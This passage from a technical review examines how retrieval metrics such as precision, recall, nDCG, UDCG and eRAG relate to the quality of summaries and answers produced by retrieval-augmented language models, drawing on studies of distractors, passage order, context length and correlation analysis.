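The choice of transcripts affected scores more than the method of handling long ones. The team tried five methods with GPT-3.5, including truncating the text and summarising it in stages. The methods scored between 33.7 and 37.7 on the ground-truth meetings, but between 24.5 and 26.1 on the meetings BM25 retrieved. The method that scored highest on the ground-truth meetings lost the most.

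### The same task with newer models

An overlapping team rebuilt both datasets in *MSRS* (Phanse, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). For the stories, they had a language model add vague plot hints to each question, and a person checked that the hints did not reveal the answer. They tested 14 retrieval setups, some with a reranker, and had Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash write summaries from what each one retrieved.

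On stories, retrieval scores predicted summary quality very well. Across the 14 stacks, the published figures give a linear correlation of 0.98 between recall at 8 and G-EVAL for both models. The two stacks that used BM25 were far behind the others, which can inflate a correlation, but without them the figure for Gemini is still 0.94.

On meetings, the correlation between recall at 3 and G-EVAL was 0.69 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemini. BM25 again did worse than its retrieval scores suggested. Its recall was 0.26, against 0.18 for the dense retriever Promptriever, but both models wrote better summaries from Promptriever's documents. Recall varied less across stacks on meetings (0.18 to 0.32) than on stories (0.23 to 0.57), which makes any relationship harder to detect.

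Some of the disagreement on meetings may be noise from relying on one summariser. The team ran four of the stacks with 12 summarisers, and the average G-EVAL scores followed recall exactly:

| Retrieval stack | R@3 on meetings | Mean G-EVAL, 12 summarisers |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.26 | 40.46 |
| NV-Embed-v2 (dense) | 0.28 | 42.12 |
| BM25 with reranker | 0.31 | 42.95 |
| NV-Embed-v2 with reranker | 0.32 | 43.54 |
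| Ground-truth documents | 1 | 48.61 |

Four stacks are too few to settle the question, but these averages are better evidence than the inversion between BM25 and Promptriever, which involved two summarisers and gaps of one to two points.

The choice of generator mattered about as much as the choice of retriever. On stories, replacing BM25 with the best retriever raised the average score by 12.8 points. When given the ground-truth chapters, GPT-5 scored 11.2 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the best model that does not reason step by step before answering.

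### Medical evidence, clinical notes and news

No one seems to have repeated Giorgi and colleagues' comparison on their own datasets with current models. The closest test on medical evidence is *MetaSyn*, by Xie, Su and colleagues (2026). They collected 422 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies on one question, and held back 86 for testing. The systems had to find the right studies among 140,585 articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and write a report. A study counted as relevant if the original reviewers had included it and the team could match it to PubMed.

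The three retrievers were BM25, a general dense retriever called BGE, and MA-Retriever, a version of BGE that the team trained on this task. Their recall at 100 was 0.65, 0.78 and 0.84, respectively. Three 2026 language models then each wrote the report in one step from the titles and abstracts of the top 200 articles. Each cell below gives the results for BM25, BGE and MA-Retriever in that order.

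| Summariser | Right studies listed in the report (%) | Key findings covered (%) | Direction of conclusion correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.4 / 49.2 / 51.2 | 32.0 / 32.8 / 31.7 | 59.3 / 52.3 / 51.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.5 / 48.5 / 51.0 | 32.7 / 33.7 / 32.1 | 55.8 / 61.6 / 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.2 / 46.8 / 48.4 | 31.5 / 34.9 / 34.7 | 52.3 / 59.3 / 55.8 |

Better recall led all three models to list more of the right studies, but the content of the reports did not consistently improve with it. Coverage of the key findings changed by at most 3.4 points between retrievers, and it was highest with BGE for every model, although MA-Retriever had better recall. Two of the models reached the right conclusion less often with MA-Retriever than with BM25. With 86 test cases, DeepSeek's drop from 59.3% to 51.2% amounts to seven reports. These results show no clear benefit to the reports'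 content from better recall, but they are too noisy to show harm.

Xie and colleagues also checked what perfect retrieval would add. They moved all the right studies to the top of GPT-5.4's list, which raised recall at 200 from 0.92 to 1. The share of the right studies that its reports included rose only from 48.4% to 48.6%. When they gave it only the right studies, the share was 48.0%, partly because eight of the 86 reports listed no studies. The model left out about half of the evidence it already had, so a better retriever could not have helped much.

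*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on clinical notes. Language models wrote free-text answers to 508 questions about the records of 68 hospital patients, and the study measured fact recall, the share of the facts in a reference answer that the model's answer contained. This is close to nugget coverage, although the task is answering questions, not writing summaries. Dense retrieval consistently beat BM25, with an advantage in fact recall of 0.09 to 0.11 for the three cheaper commercial models. The main results evaluate the answers but not the lists of retrieved notes, so they show that the retriever matters but not whether P@K or R@K would have identified the better one.

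Cahoon and colleagues also found that system rankings can depend on the reference answer. For a sample of questions, physicians approved several answers, and the team rescored each response against the one that matched it best. Average fact recall rose by 0.12. The best and worst systems kept their ranks, but one system in between moved from tenth to fourth. Most of the experiments above compared each summary with a single reference.

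In *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, Pratapa and Mitamura (2025) compared a smaller and a larger embedding model from the same family as retrievers. They used 92 sets of about 100 news articles or conversations, which language models had written for an earlier benchmark, and chose the amount of retrieved text separately for each combination of retriever and summariser. The larger model gave better summaries with six of the 12 summarisers and worse ones with the other six. Their results do not include precision or recall, so the larger model may not have been the better retriever on this collection.

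Their results are more informative about K. Eight of the summarisers could accept 128,000 tokens, enough for all or nearly all of the documents in a set, which puts recall at or close to 1. All eight did better with a smaller selection from either retriever. Llama 3.3 70B scored 31.9 with all or nearly all of the documents and 35.9 with the smaller retriever's selection. Phanse and colleagues found the same with a stronger model and a larger collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro can accept a million tokens, so they gave it every story chapter. It scored 61.3 on G-EVAL, against 70.6 with a strong retriever's selection and 76.7 with only the ground-truth chapters.

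## Experiments that alter the retrieved documents on purpose

Two retrievers differ in many ways, so comparing them rarely shows which difference changed the summaries. Researchers can isolate a cause by changing one thing about a fixed set of documents and running the generator again.

### Simulated retrieval errors

Giorgi and colleagues ran six tests in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* that altered the retrieved documents on purpose. They started from the ground-truth documents for each summary, so precision and recall were both 1 before any change.

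| Change | What it imitates | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant documents | A K that is too large | Falls | Stays at 1 |
| Delete documents | A retriever that misses some | Stays at 1 | Falls |
| Replace relevant documents with irrelevant ones | The right K with some wrong documents | Falls | Falls equally |
| Duplicate documents | Copies in the collection | Stays at 1 if copies count as relevant | Stays at 1 |
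| Reorder documents | A different ranking | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 |
| Translate documents into Danish and back | Small differences in wording | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 |

The team used two methods to choose which documents to change. To imitate a very weak retriever, they chose at random. To imitate a strong one, they deleted ground-truth documents starting with those least similar to the reference summary, and added irrelevant documents starting with those most similar to it. They raised the share of changed documents from 0 to 100% and measured the change in ROUGE for the same fine-tuned summarisers as before.

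Irrelevant documents clearly harmed the summaries. With a simulated strong retriever, the summarisers were more sensitive to wrongly added documents than to wrongly deleted ones. Some errors caused large drops in ROUGE even when they affected fewer than 20% of the documents, and the summarisers that did best on clean input had the largest drops.

The deletion test is the most informative about recall. Deleting half the documents leaves precision at 1 and lowers recall to 0.5, whichever half is deleted. But deleting even a few documents at random caused large drops in ROUGE, while deleting the least useful ones first had little effect until more than 60% were gone. So summaries could have very different ROUGE scores at the same precision and recall.

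Giorgi and colleagues suggest that the deletions may have been harmless because the summarisers use only a few of their input documents, or because the reference summaries draw on only a few. The second explanation has some support. On Multi-XScience, copying the single input document that best matched the reference scored only 0.8 ROUGE points below the trained summariser. The 60% threshold is also less impressive on Multi-News, where the average example has 2.7 articles and deleting 60% leaves about one.

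Duplicates made almost no difference, even when the team copied more than 80% of the documents. However, the team kept the originals and added the copies, whereas in a list with a fixed K each copy would displace another document. The result still helps explain the harm from irrelevant articles. Copies and irrelevant articles both leave less room for the other articles, but copies did little harm, so the content of the irrelevant articles was probably a bigger problem than the space they took up.

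Translating the documents into Danish and back had little effect compared with the other changes. Shuffling them had no significant effect on four of the five datasets, but on WCEP-10 it lowered PRIMERA's score by 0.86 ROUGE points and LSG-BART's by 0.98. The articles in WCEP-10 were partly sorted by relevance, so the models may have learned to give more weight to the first ones.

These effects would probably differ in size for 2026 models. The summarisers were trained only on ground-truth documents, so they had little practice in ignoring irrelevant ones, and the team did not run these tests on GPT-3.5, the only general-purpose model in the study. The lesson about deleting documents depends less on the model, because it comes mainly from what the documents contain.

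### Distractors

To measure how much an irrelevant document misleads a generator, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a language model a question and one irrelevant passage. They told it to answer from the passage, or to output a fixed refusal if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(refusal | q, p)

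which is the probability that the model answers when it should refuse. The team called passages above 0.8 hard distractors and passages below 0.2 weak ones.

One test question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, but a passage that a language model wrote for the test mentions a popular mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given this passage and one with the right answer, the small model Falcon-3-3B named *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage's distracting effect was 1.0 for Falcon and 0.04 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Over many passages, though, different models' scores correlated strongly, so the models tended to go wrong on the same ones.

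Amiraz and colleagues then tested seven open models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers. Adding one weak distractor to the relevant passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Adding one hard distractor lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points, with the smallest loss for Llama 3.3 70B.

Trappolini and colleagues used longer prompts with one relevant passage and four distractors, either all weak or all hard.

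| Model | Accuracy with weak distractors (%) | Accuracy with hard distractors (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 82.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3 | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.0 | 78.9 | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3 | 82.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.8 | 78.7 | 9.1 |

Precision at 5 is 0.2 in both columns, and recall, nDCG, MAP and MRR are also the same. Trappolini and colleagues used this result to argue for a new metric, UDCG, that subtracts credit for distractors.

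### Why better retrievers return worse distractors

Retrievers rank a passage highly because it resembles an answer to the query, and that resemblance can also mislead the generator. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the list distracted the generator more than those lower down. Adding a reranker increased the average distracting effect among the top five.

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave three models one passage with the answer and a growing number of wrong passages. The wrong passages came from the dense retriever e5, from Contriever, from BM25 or from random sampling. Accuracy generally fell as the number of wrong passages grew, and it fell more with passages from e5, the best of the retrievers, than with those from BM25 or random sampling. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not retrieved ones.

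In one example, the question is when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, and the recorded answer is "Till September". All five of e5's wrong passages are about the climate or geography of Nigeria, while BM25's include one on wind direction in general and one on the climate of the United Kingdom. The method treated any passage without the exact answer text as wrong, which is a weakness here because one of BM25's passages mentions that south-west winds bring heavy rain to part of Nigeria and that the wet season there ends in September.

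The team saw the same pattern with complete retrieved lists. On Natural Questions, e5 placed a relevant passage in the top 40 for 90% of questions, and BM25 did so for 73%. With e5, the accuracy of all four models first rose with K, then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell slightly. Precision doesn't explain this difference, because e5 had both the higher precision and the steeper decline.

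Jin and colleagues give exact figures for versions of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained to answer from retrieved passages:

| K | Accuracy after 5,000 training examples (%) | Accuracy after 200,000 training examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 59.1 | 62.9 |
| 30 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| 40 | 55.8 | 59.8 |

Accuracy fell by three to four points between K = 10 and K = 40, even though each training example also contained 40 passages.

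These results don't mean that a team should choose a weaker retriever. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, counted the hard distractors returned by four retrieval stacks and measured the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B with each stack. The figures are averages over three question sets, with the passages in random order.

| Retrieval stack | Questions with a hard distractor in the top 10 (%) | Accuracy with top 5 (%) | Accuracy with top 10 (%) |
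|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 55.9 |
| BM25 with reranker | 59.6 | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| BGE (dense) | 62.8 | 68.4 | 68.9 |
| BGE with reranker | 65.5 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

The stacks that returned more hard distractors were also up to 20 points more accurate, because they found relevant passages more often. This suggests that distractors reduce the benefit of a better retriever but don't cancel it. They matter more for the choice of K, since going from five passages to ten added 4.9 points with BM25 but less than one point with the other stacks.

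### Distractors and newer models

Most models in these tests are small open ones from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models handle plainly irrelevant text better. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), adding random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by only 0.5 to 3.0 points on three question-answering tasks that supply documents. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help too. In *QMFOL* (2026), a test made of logic puzzles, including 20 unnecessary rules lowered GPT-5.4's score by 13.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 points at its high reasoning setting.

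Documents that look like valid evidence are still a serious problem. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.4-mini, at high reasoning effort, on questions whose answers change over time. The model scored 70.8 when it received only the right documents. Adding outdated documents lowered the score to 64.6, and three harder mixtures of distractors lowered it to 55.6, 43.1 and 34.0. The four prompts with distractors were of similar length, so the type of distractor explains most of the differences in score. Reranking or filtering the documents first did not close the gap.

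The researchers built those prompts to be difficult, and ordinary search results would probably do less damage. Still, the result counts against Dallaire's suggestion that well-prompted current models can resist closely related distractors, at least for a smaller model and for facts that go out of date. All of these tests scored answers to questions. A long summary may suffer less, because a distractor can add one false statement without displacing the correct ones. In that case, a score such as nugget coverage would not reflect the error.

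### The position of the relevant document

P@K and R@K ignore the order of the retrieved documents, while nDCG gives higher scores when relevant documents come first. Controlled tests do not fully support either approach. Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B one relevant passage and four distractors, and placed the relevant passage in each of the five positions. Position 5 is closest to the question at the end of the prompt.

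| Position of the relevant passage | nDCG | Accuracy with weak distractors only (%) | Accuracy with a hard distractor in position 3 (%) | Accuracy with a hard distractor in position 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 80.8 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 79.2 | – | 71.6 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 79.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 82.7 | 76.7 | – |

With only weak distractors, accuracy followed a U shape across positions and was highest at position 5, where nDCG is lowest. When the team moved a hard distractor through the list, its distracting effect was also larger near the ends (36 to 44%) than in the middle (28 to 34%).

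Moving the relevant passage had a modest effect, however, changing accuracy by up to five points across the models in these controlled tests. For Qwen, which showed the strongest effect among them, the U-shaped accuracy curve spans 3.7 points, while one hard distractor lowered accuracy by about six points.

In realistic prompts the effect nearly disappeared. Cuconasu and colleagues took the actual top 5 and top 10 from each stack and compared random order with four other arrangements, including the retriever's own order, its reverse, and one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions the model used best. Only one of the 56 comparisons with random order was statistically significant, when about three would be expected by chance alone. The team explains that relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so moving the top-ranked passages into the best positions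 helps both.

The questions may partly explain this. Without any documents, Llama 3.3 70B answered 92% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and about 72% on average across the three sets. With the top five passages it reached about 75%, so their order could make little difference. Order may matter more for private or recent documents.

The effect of passage order also depends on K. Jin and colleagues put the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end of the prompt and the lowest-ranked in the middle. This made a negligible difference for short lists but consistently improved accuracy for long ones. A team that gives the model 5 or 10 passages can probably ignore their order, but order is worth testing with 40 or more.

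### Length on its own

A larger K makes the input longer and also adds distractors. To separate the two effects, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted either unrelated essays or blank spaces between the information and the question in short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*). They also asked each model to repeat the original information word for word, to check that it could still find it.

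With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B repeated the information perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank spaces. In one case, with 25,000 spaces, a model stated that it could not calculate x3, although it had just listed every value it needed. Accuracy still fell when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that the only remaining difference was the greater distance between the information and the question.

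Much of the loss for the two small models came within the first 7,000 tokens. Forty of Jin and colleagues' passages take up roughly 8,000 tokens, so length may explain some of the decline they attributed to distractors. But length cannot explain why passages from e5 did more harm than the same number from BM25.

Larger models were less affected, and the effect varied more. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on a simple addition task, at most 2.1 points on general knowledge, and 7.0 to 8.5 points on school mathematics. Gemini scored six to nine points higher on the mathematics problems with the blanks than without them. This section omits the Claude 3.5 results because they are identical for two different tasks, which looks like an error. On a separate test of long prompts, asking GPT-4o to repeat the relevant information before answering improved its results by up to 4%.

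These tasks involve neither retrieval nor summaries, and all the models predate 2026. In the earlier result, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better summaries from selected story chapters than from all of them. That test is closer to practice, but it does not separate the effect of length from that of irrelevant content. The evidence that length alone harms the performance of current models is therefore weak.

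### A different kind of recall

Many dense retrievers do not compare the query with every embedding in the collection, because that would take too long. They use approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) search, which examines only part of the collection and can miss some of the closest embeddings. Engineers tune it on a score that is also called recall at K:

ANN recall at K = returned documents that are among the true K nearest ÷ K

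ANN recall measures how well the fast search reproduces the results of a slow, exact one, and it uses no relevance labels. If the nearest embeddings all belong to irrelevant documents, a system can have an ANN recall of 1 and find nothing useful.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, lowered ANN recall and checked the effect on generated answers. They replaced some of the ten nearest documents for each query with the next nearest, from rank 11 onwards. At a recall of 0.4, six of the ten documents were substitutes. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote an answer from each list. They compared these answers with human-written ones for the first three datasets in the table, and with answers the same model had written from the exact top ten for the other two.

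| Dataset | Documents in the collection | Grade from a language model, out of 10 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66,581 | 9.13–9.19 | 0.75–0.76 |
| MS MARCO | 78,675 | 8.95–9.01 | 0.76 |
| PubMedQA | 3,358 | 8.66–8.73 | 0.80 |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 8.80–8.92 | 0.86–0.87 |
| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 8.71–8.83 | 0.81–0.84 |

Across recall levels from 0.4 to 1, the grades varied by at most 0.12 points. A third measure, the similarity between embeddings of the two answers, varied more. At a recall of 0.4, it was 5.7% lower on NFCorpus than with exact search.

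Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis conclude that ANN recall overstates the harm from approximate search. They propose a score that compares the distances of the returned documents with those of the true nearest ones. On their data, this score stayed at 0.93 or above and was much closer than recall to the normalised answer quality. This is weak evidence for the score, because quality hardly changed and a constant score of 1 would also have been close.

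The team also did not test lists of useless documents to see how low the quality scores could go. The grades may therefore have stayed near 9 because the grading was lenient or because the model already knew many of the answers. The only generator was a small model from 2024, and in Giorgi and colleagues' experiments, better summarisers were more sensitive to retrieval errors. Average recall can also hide a few queries on which the search does very badly. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which systems with similar average ANN recall gave noticeably different answers.

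The finding is still useful to a team that runs a dense retriever, because it suggests that a faster index with lower ANN recall may be good enough as long as the documents it returns are nearly as close to the query as the ones it misses. It does not show that a retriever can miss relevant documents without harm, because the researchers did not report how many of the replaced documents, or of their substitutes, were relevant.

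## Correlation studies on question answering

Experiments that deliberately alter documents show how a good retrieval score can mislead, but not how often that happens with ordinary questions. To find out, researchers score many retrieved lists and the answers a generator writes from them, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores always rise together, and 0 means they are unrelated. Most of this work uses questions with short answers, because a name or a date is much easier to check than a summary.

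### Reading a correlation

A topic-level correlation covers one retriever and many queries, and it is high if the queries with better retrieval scores also get better answers. A system-level correlation covers many retrievers, and it is high if the retrievers with better scores, averaged over all the queries, also lead to better answers on average. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021), which studies summary metrics, also compares different outputs for the same input. The equivalent in retrieval is to compare several lists of documents for the same question.

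A team choosing a retriever needs system-level evidence, but the main studies of question answering used the other two designs. Topic-level correlations also reflect differences between the queries. Suppose a retriever does well on questions about obscure subjects, because they contain rare names, and badly on questions about famous subjects, which the generator can answer from its training. The correlation could then be close to zero, even if a better retriever would improve the answers about obscure subjects.

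System-level correlations can mislead in the opposite direction, because separating a very good system from a very bad one is easy. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* that ROUGE had almost no correlation with human rankings of summarisers when they compared only pairs of systems less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart. Similarly, a retrieval score might separate BM25 from a strong reranker without helping a team choose between two strong rerankers.

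The studies also use different coefficients. Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores come to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Kendall's τ counts pairs:

τ = (A − D) ÷ √((A + D + T) × (A + D + U))

A is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and T and U are the pairs that tie on only one of the scores. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the scores order three out of four pairs the same way. Ties matter in question answering because an answer is often either right or wrong. Precision over 50 documents can take 51 values, so many pairs differ in precision but tie on the answer, which keeps τ below 1. Spearman's coefficient is usually larger than Kendall's on the same data, so figures from studies that use different coefficients are not directly comparable.

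Measurement error shrinks a correlation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences and not from error. The standard formula, which appears in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Relevance labels and answer scores both contain errors, so a strong relationship can produce only a modest observed correlation. For example, if the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation is about 0.52. The choice of answer score also affects the result. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), three automatic measures of the same answers correlated with each other at only 0.61 to 0.84.

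In *The reliability paradox*, a study of psychological tests, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out that reliability also falls when the people tested differ little from one another, even if the measurement error stays the same. Reliability would likewise be lower in a study that compared very similar retrievers.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula should recover the true correlation, but this works badly in small, noisy samples. In a simulation from *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If the same model labels the documents and writes or grades the answers, the scores may share errors, which can inflate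 the observed correlation.

### Labels from the generator itself

Salemi and Zamani's 2024 study was an early attempt to measure the relationship directly. They argued that the best judge of a document is the generator that will use it, and proposed a method called eRAG. For each of the K retrieved documents, the generator answers the question from that document alone, and the score of the answer becomes the document's label:

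label(d) = score(answer to q written from d alone, reference answer)

These labels then replace the usual relevance labels in precision, recall, nDCG or any other metric. In the researchers' tests, the method was about 2.5 times faster on average than running the generator on the full list.

They tested it on five datasets from KILT, a benchmark of tasks that rely on Wikipedia. Three consist of questions with short answers. In FEVER, the task is to judge whether a claim is true, and in Wizard of Wikipedia, it is to write the next reply in a conversation. The generator was T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model that they trained to use 50 retrieved passages at once. The table shows the topic-level Kendall correlation between recall and the final answer score when BM25 retrieved the passages.

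| Dataset | Human labels | Passage contains the answer | Labels from Mistral 7B | eRAG labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| HotpotQA | 0.11 | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| FEVER | 0.05 | – | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.02 | – | 0.00 | – |

Salemi and Zamani concluded that human labels have only a minor correlation with the final result. The human labels in KILT apply to whole Wikipedia pages, but the researchers split the pages into passages of at most 100 words and counted every passage from a relevant page as relevant, including those that don't help with the question. This would lower the correlation even if accurate passage labels predicted answer quality well. Checking whether a passage contains the answer gave a higher correlation on all three question sets. The figures for Mistral 7B may also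 reflect poor labelling, since it is a small model from 2023.

The recall in these results is effectively hit rate. Wherever the study gives both figures, they are identical to three decimal places. This is most likely because the calculation counted only the relevant passages among the 50 retrieved, so recall was 1 whenever the list contained at least one. The 0.22 correlation for Natural Questions therefore measures how strongly finding any passage from the right page is associated with a correct answer. Precision with the same labels had a correlation of 0.16.

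Wizard of Wikipedia is the only one of the five tasks with longer outputs, so it is the closest to summarisation. With human labels, every metric's correlation with the output score was between 0.01 and 0.02 when BM25 retrieved the documents and between 0.04 and 0.06 when Contriever did. With eRAG labels, precision reached 0.50 and 0.54 respectively. The low correlations are weak evidence about summaries, because the score counts words shared with a single reference reply, and many different replies could suit the same conversation.

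As the number of retrieved documents increased, the correlation fell for every type of label. Salemi and Zamani explain that the labels treat each document separately, while the generator combines information from all of them. Correlations were similar for generators with 60 million and 220 million parameters, but both are very small by current standards.

### Subtracting credit for distractors

Trappolini and colleagues also use the generator to label passages, but their labels can be negative. The utility of passage p for question q is

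u(q, p) = r(q, p) × (1 − P(refusal | q, p))

where r is 1 if the passage is relevant and −1 if it is not. The rest of the formula is the one that Amiraz and colleagues use for the distracting effect, so a hard distractor has a utility close to −1. A relevant passage that the generator can't use has a utility close to 0.

Their metric is UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain). The version that needs no training is

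UDCG = σ((sum of positive utilities) ÷ K + γ × (sum of negative utilities) ÷ K)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) keeps the score between 0 and 1. The weight γ sets how much distractors count, and the team found that 1/3 worked well across models and datasets. For example, suppose K is 5 and the list has one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9. UDCG is 0.54 if the other four passages are weak distractors at −0.1 each and 0.49 if they are hard distractors at −0.9 each, while precision is 0.2 in both cases.

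The team also trained a version with a separate weight for each position in the list. It did about as well as the simple version, which fits the earlier finding that order matters little in short, realistic prompts.

For each question, the researchers built ten lists of five passages, sampled at random from a dense retriever's top 25. Half the lists contained at least one relevant passage and half contained none. Six open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B, used each list to answer the question or refused. The researchers ranked the ten lists by outcome, with correct answers first, refusals second and wrong answers last, and calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and each metric's. The table gives averages over the six models.

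| Dataset | nDCG | Hit rate | Precision | eRAG labels | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| PopQA | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| NoMIRACL | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

The standard metrics did much better here than in Salemi and Zamani's study. For individual models and datasets, their correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.80. Precision beat nDCG in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, so nDCG's extra credit for higher ranks made its predictions worse.

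However, part of these correlations comes from the team's rule that only a list with a relevant passage can lead to a correct answer. Lists without one have a precision of zero, so precision was bound to be related to the outcome to some degree. Random samples from 25 passages also differ more from one another than the lists that two good retrievers would return for the same question, so the correlations may be too optimistic for a team comparing such retrievers.

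Trappolini and colleagues report that UDCG improves the correlation by up to 36% over traditional metrics. Averaged over all 30 combinations, the correlation is 0.54 for nDCG, 0.58 for precision and 0.64 for UDCG, a gain of 18% over nDCG and 11% over precision. The penalty for distractors explains only some of the gain, since removing it on Natural Questions lowered the correlation by 4% on average. Replacing yes-or-no labels with the generator's response to each relevant passage seems to matter at least as much.

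The penalty had a clearer effect when the team used the labels to choose passages. Choosing the best five of 25 passages by utility instead of relevance raised the share of correct answers by only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, but it cut wrong answers roughly in half. For Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, and refusals made up most of the difference. The drop in wrong answers is probably more relevant to summaries, where a distractor is likely to add a false statement.

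### Why eRAG did well in one study and badly in the other

On Natural Questions, eRAG labels had the best correlation in Salemi and Zamani's study and the worst in the study by Trappolini and colleagues. On PopQA and NoMIRACL, the correlation for eRAG labels was about zero. The two studies differ in several ways, and neither varied these one at a time, so the main cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

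The largest difference may be that Salemi and Zamani compared different questions, while Trappolini and colleagues compared ten lists for the same question. If the generator already knows the answer to a question, it will tend to answer correctly from each document alone and also from the full list, so the labels and the final score will both be high. When the question is the same, so is the generator's knowledge, and it can't help predict which of the ten lists will do best.

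The treatment of refusals also worked against eRAG. In the second study, when a list has no relevant passage, a refusal ranks above a wrong answer. But eRAG labels are never negative, so a passage that misleads the generator cannot score lower than one that leads it to refuse. It can even score higher, because Trappolini and colleagues calculated the labels with ROUGE-L. That metric gives a wrong answer some credit if it shares words with the reference, while a refusal usually shares none. Salemi and Zamani had used exact matches for short answers, which avoids this problem.

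The generators also had different instructions and amounts of text. T5-small learned to answer from 50 passages, while the later models received five and were told to refuse if the passages were insufficient. When Trappolini and colleagues chose the best five passages by eRAG label, only 71 to 77% of the lists contained a relevant passage, compared with 87% when they chose by relevance. Choosing by eRAG label therefore sometimes put an irrelevant passage ahead of a relevant one.

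### Predicting a generator with its own labels

Labels from the generator can reveal problems that relevance labels miss. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives the example of a question about who won the most MVP awards in the NBA. One relevant passage mentions a player who won the award a record six times but doesn't name him. The model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without any documents, but got the answer wrong when given the passage. A human assessor could reasonably label the passage as relevant, while eRAG would give it a score of zero.

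But a high correlation between these labels and the quality of the final answer is partly circular, because the same model produces both. If a generator ignored its documents and always gave the same answer to a given question, every document's label would match the final answer's score. eRAG would then have a perfect correlation across questions, even though no change of retriever could improve the answers. This circularity may partly explain eRAG's strong result on Wizard of Wikipedia, where a small model could have written similar replies from almost any passage.

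One remedy is to subtract the score of an answer written without documents, which leaves the gain from retrieval. Zhang and colleagues do this for single documents, and Tian and colleagues do it for a whole list. In the extreme case above, the gain is zero for every question. Tian and colleagues tried to predict both the gain and the answer score on 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, using signals that need no relevance labels, such as the score of the top document or the similarity among the retrieved documents. With two documents per question, no single signal had a Spearman correlation above 0.20 with the gain or 0.30 with the answer score, and some correlations were slightly negative.

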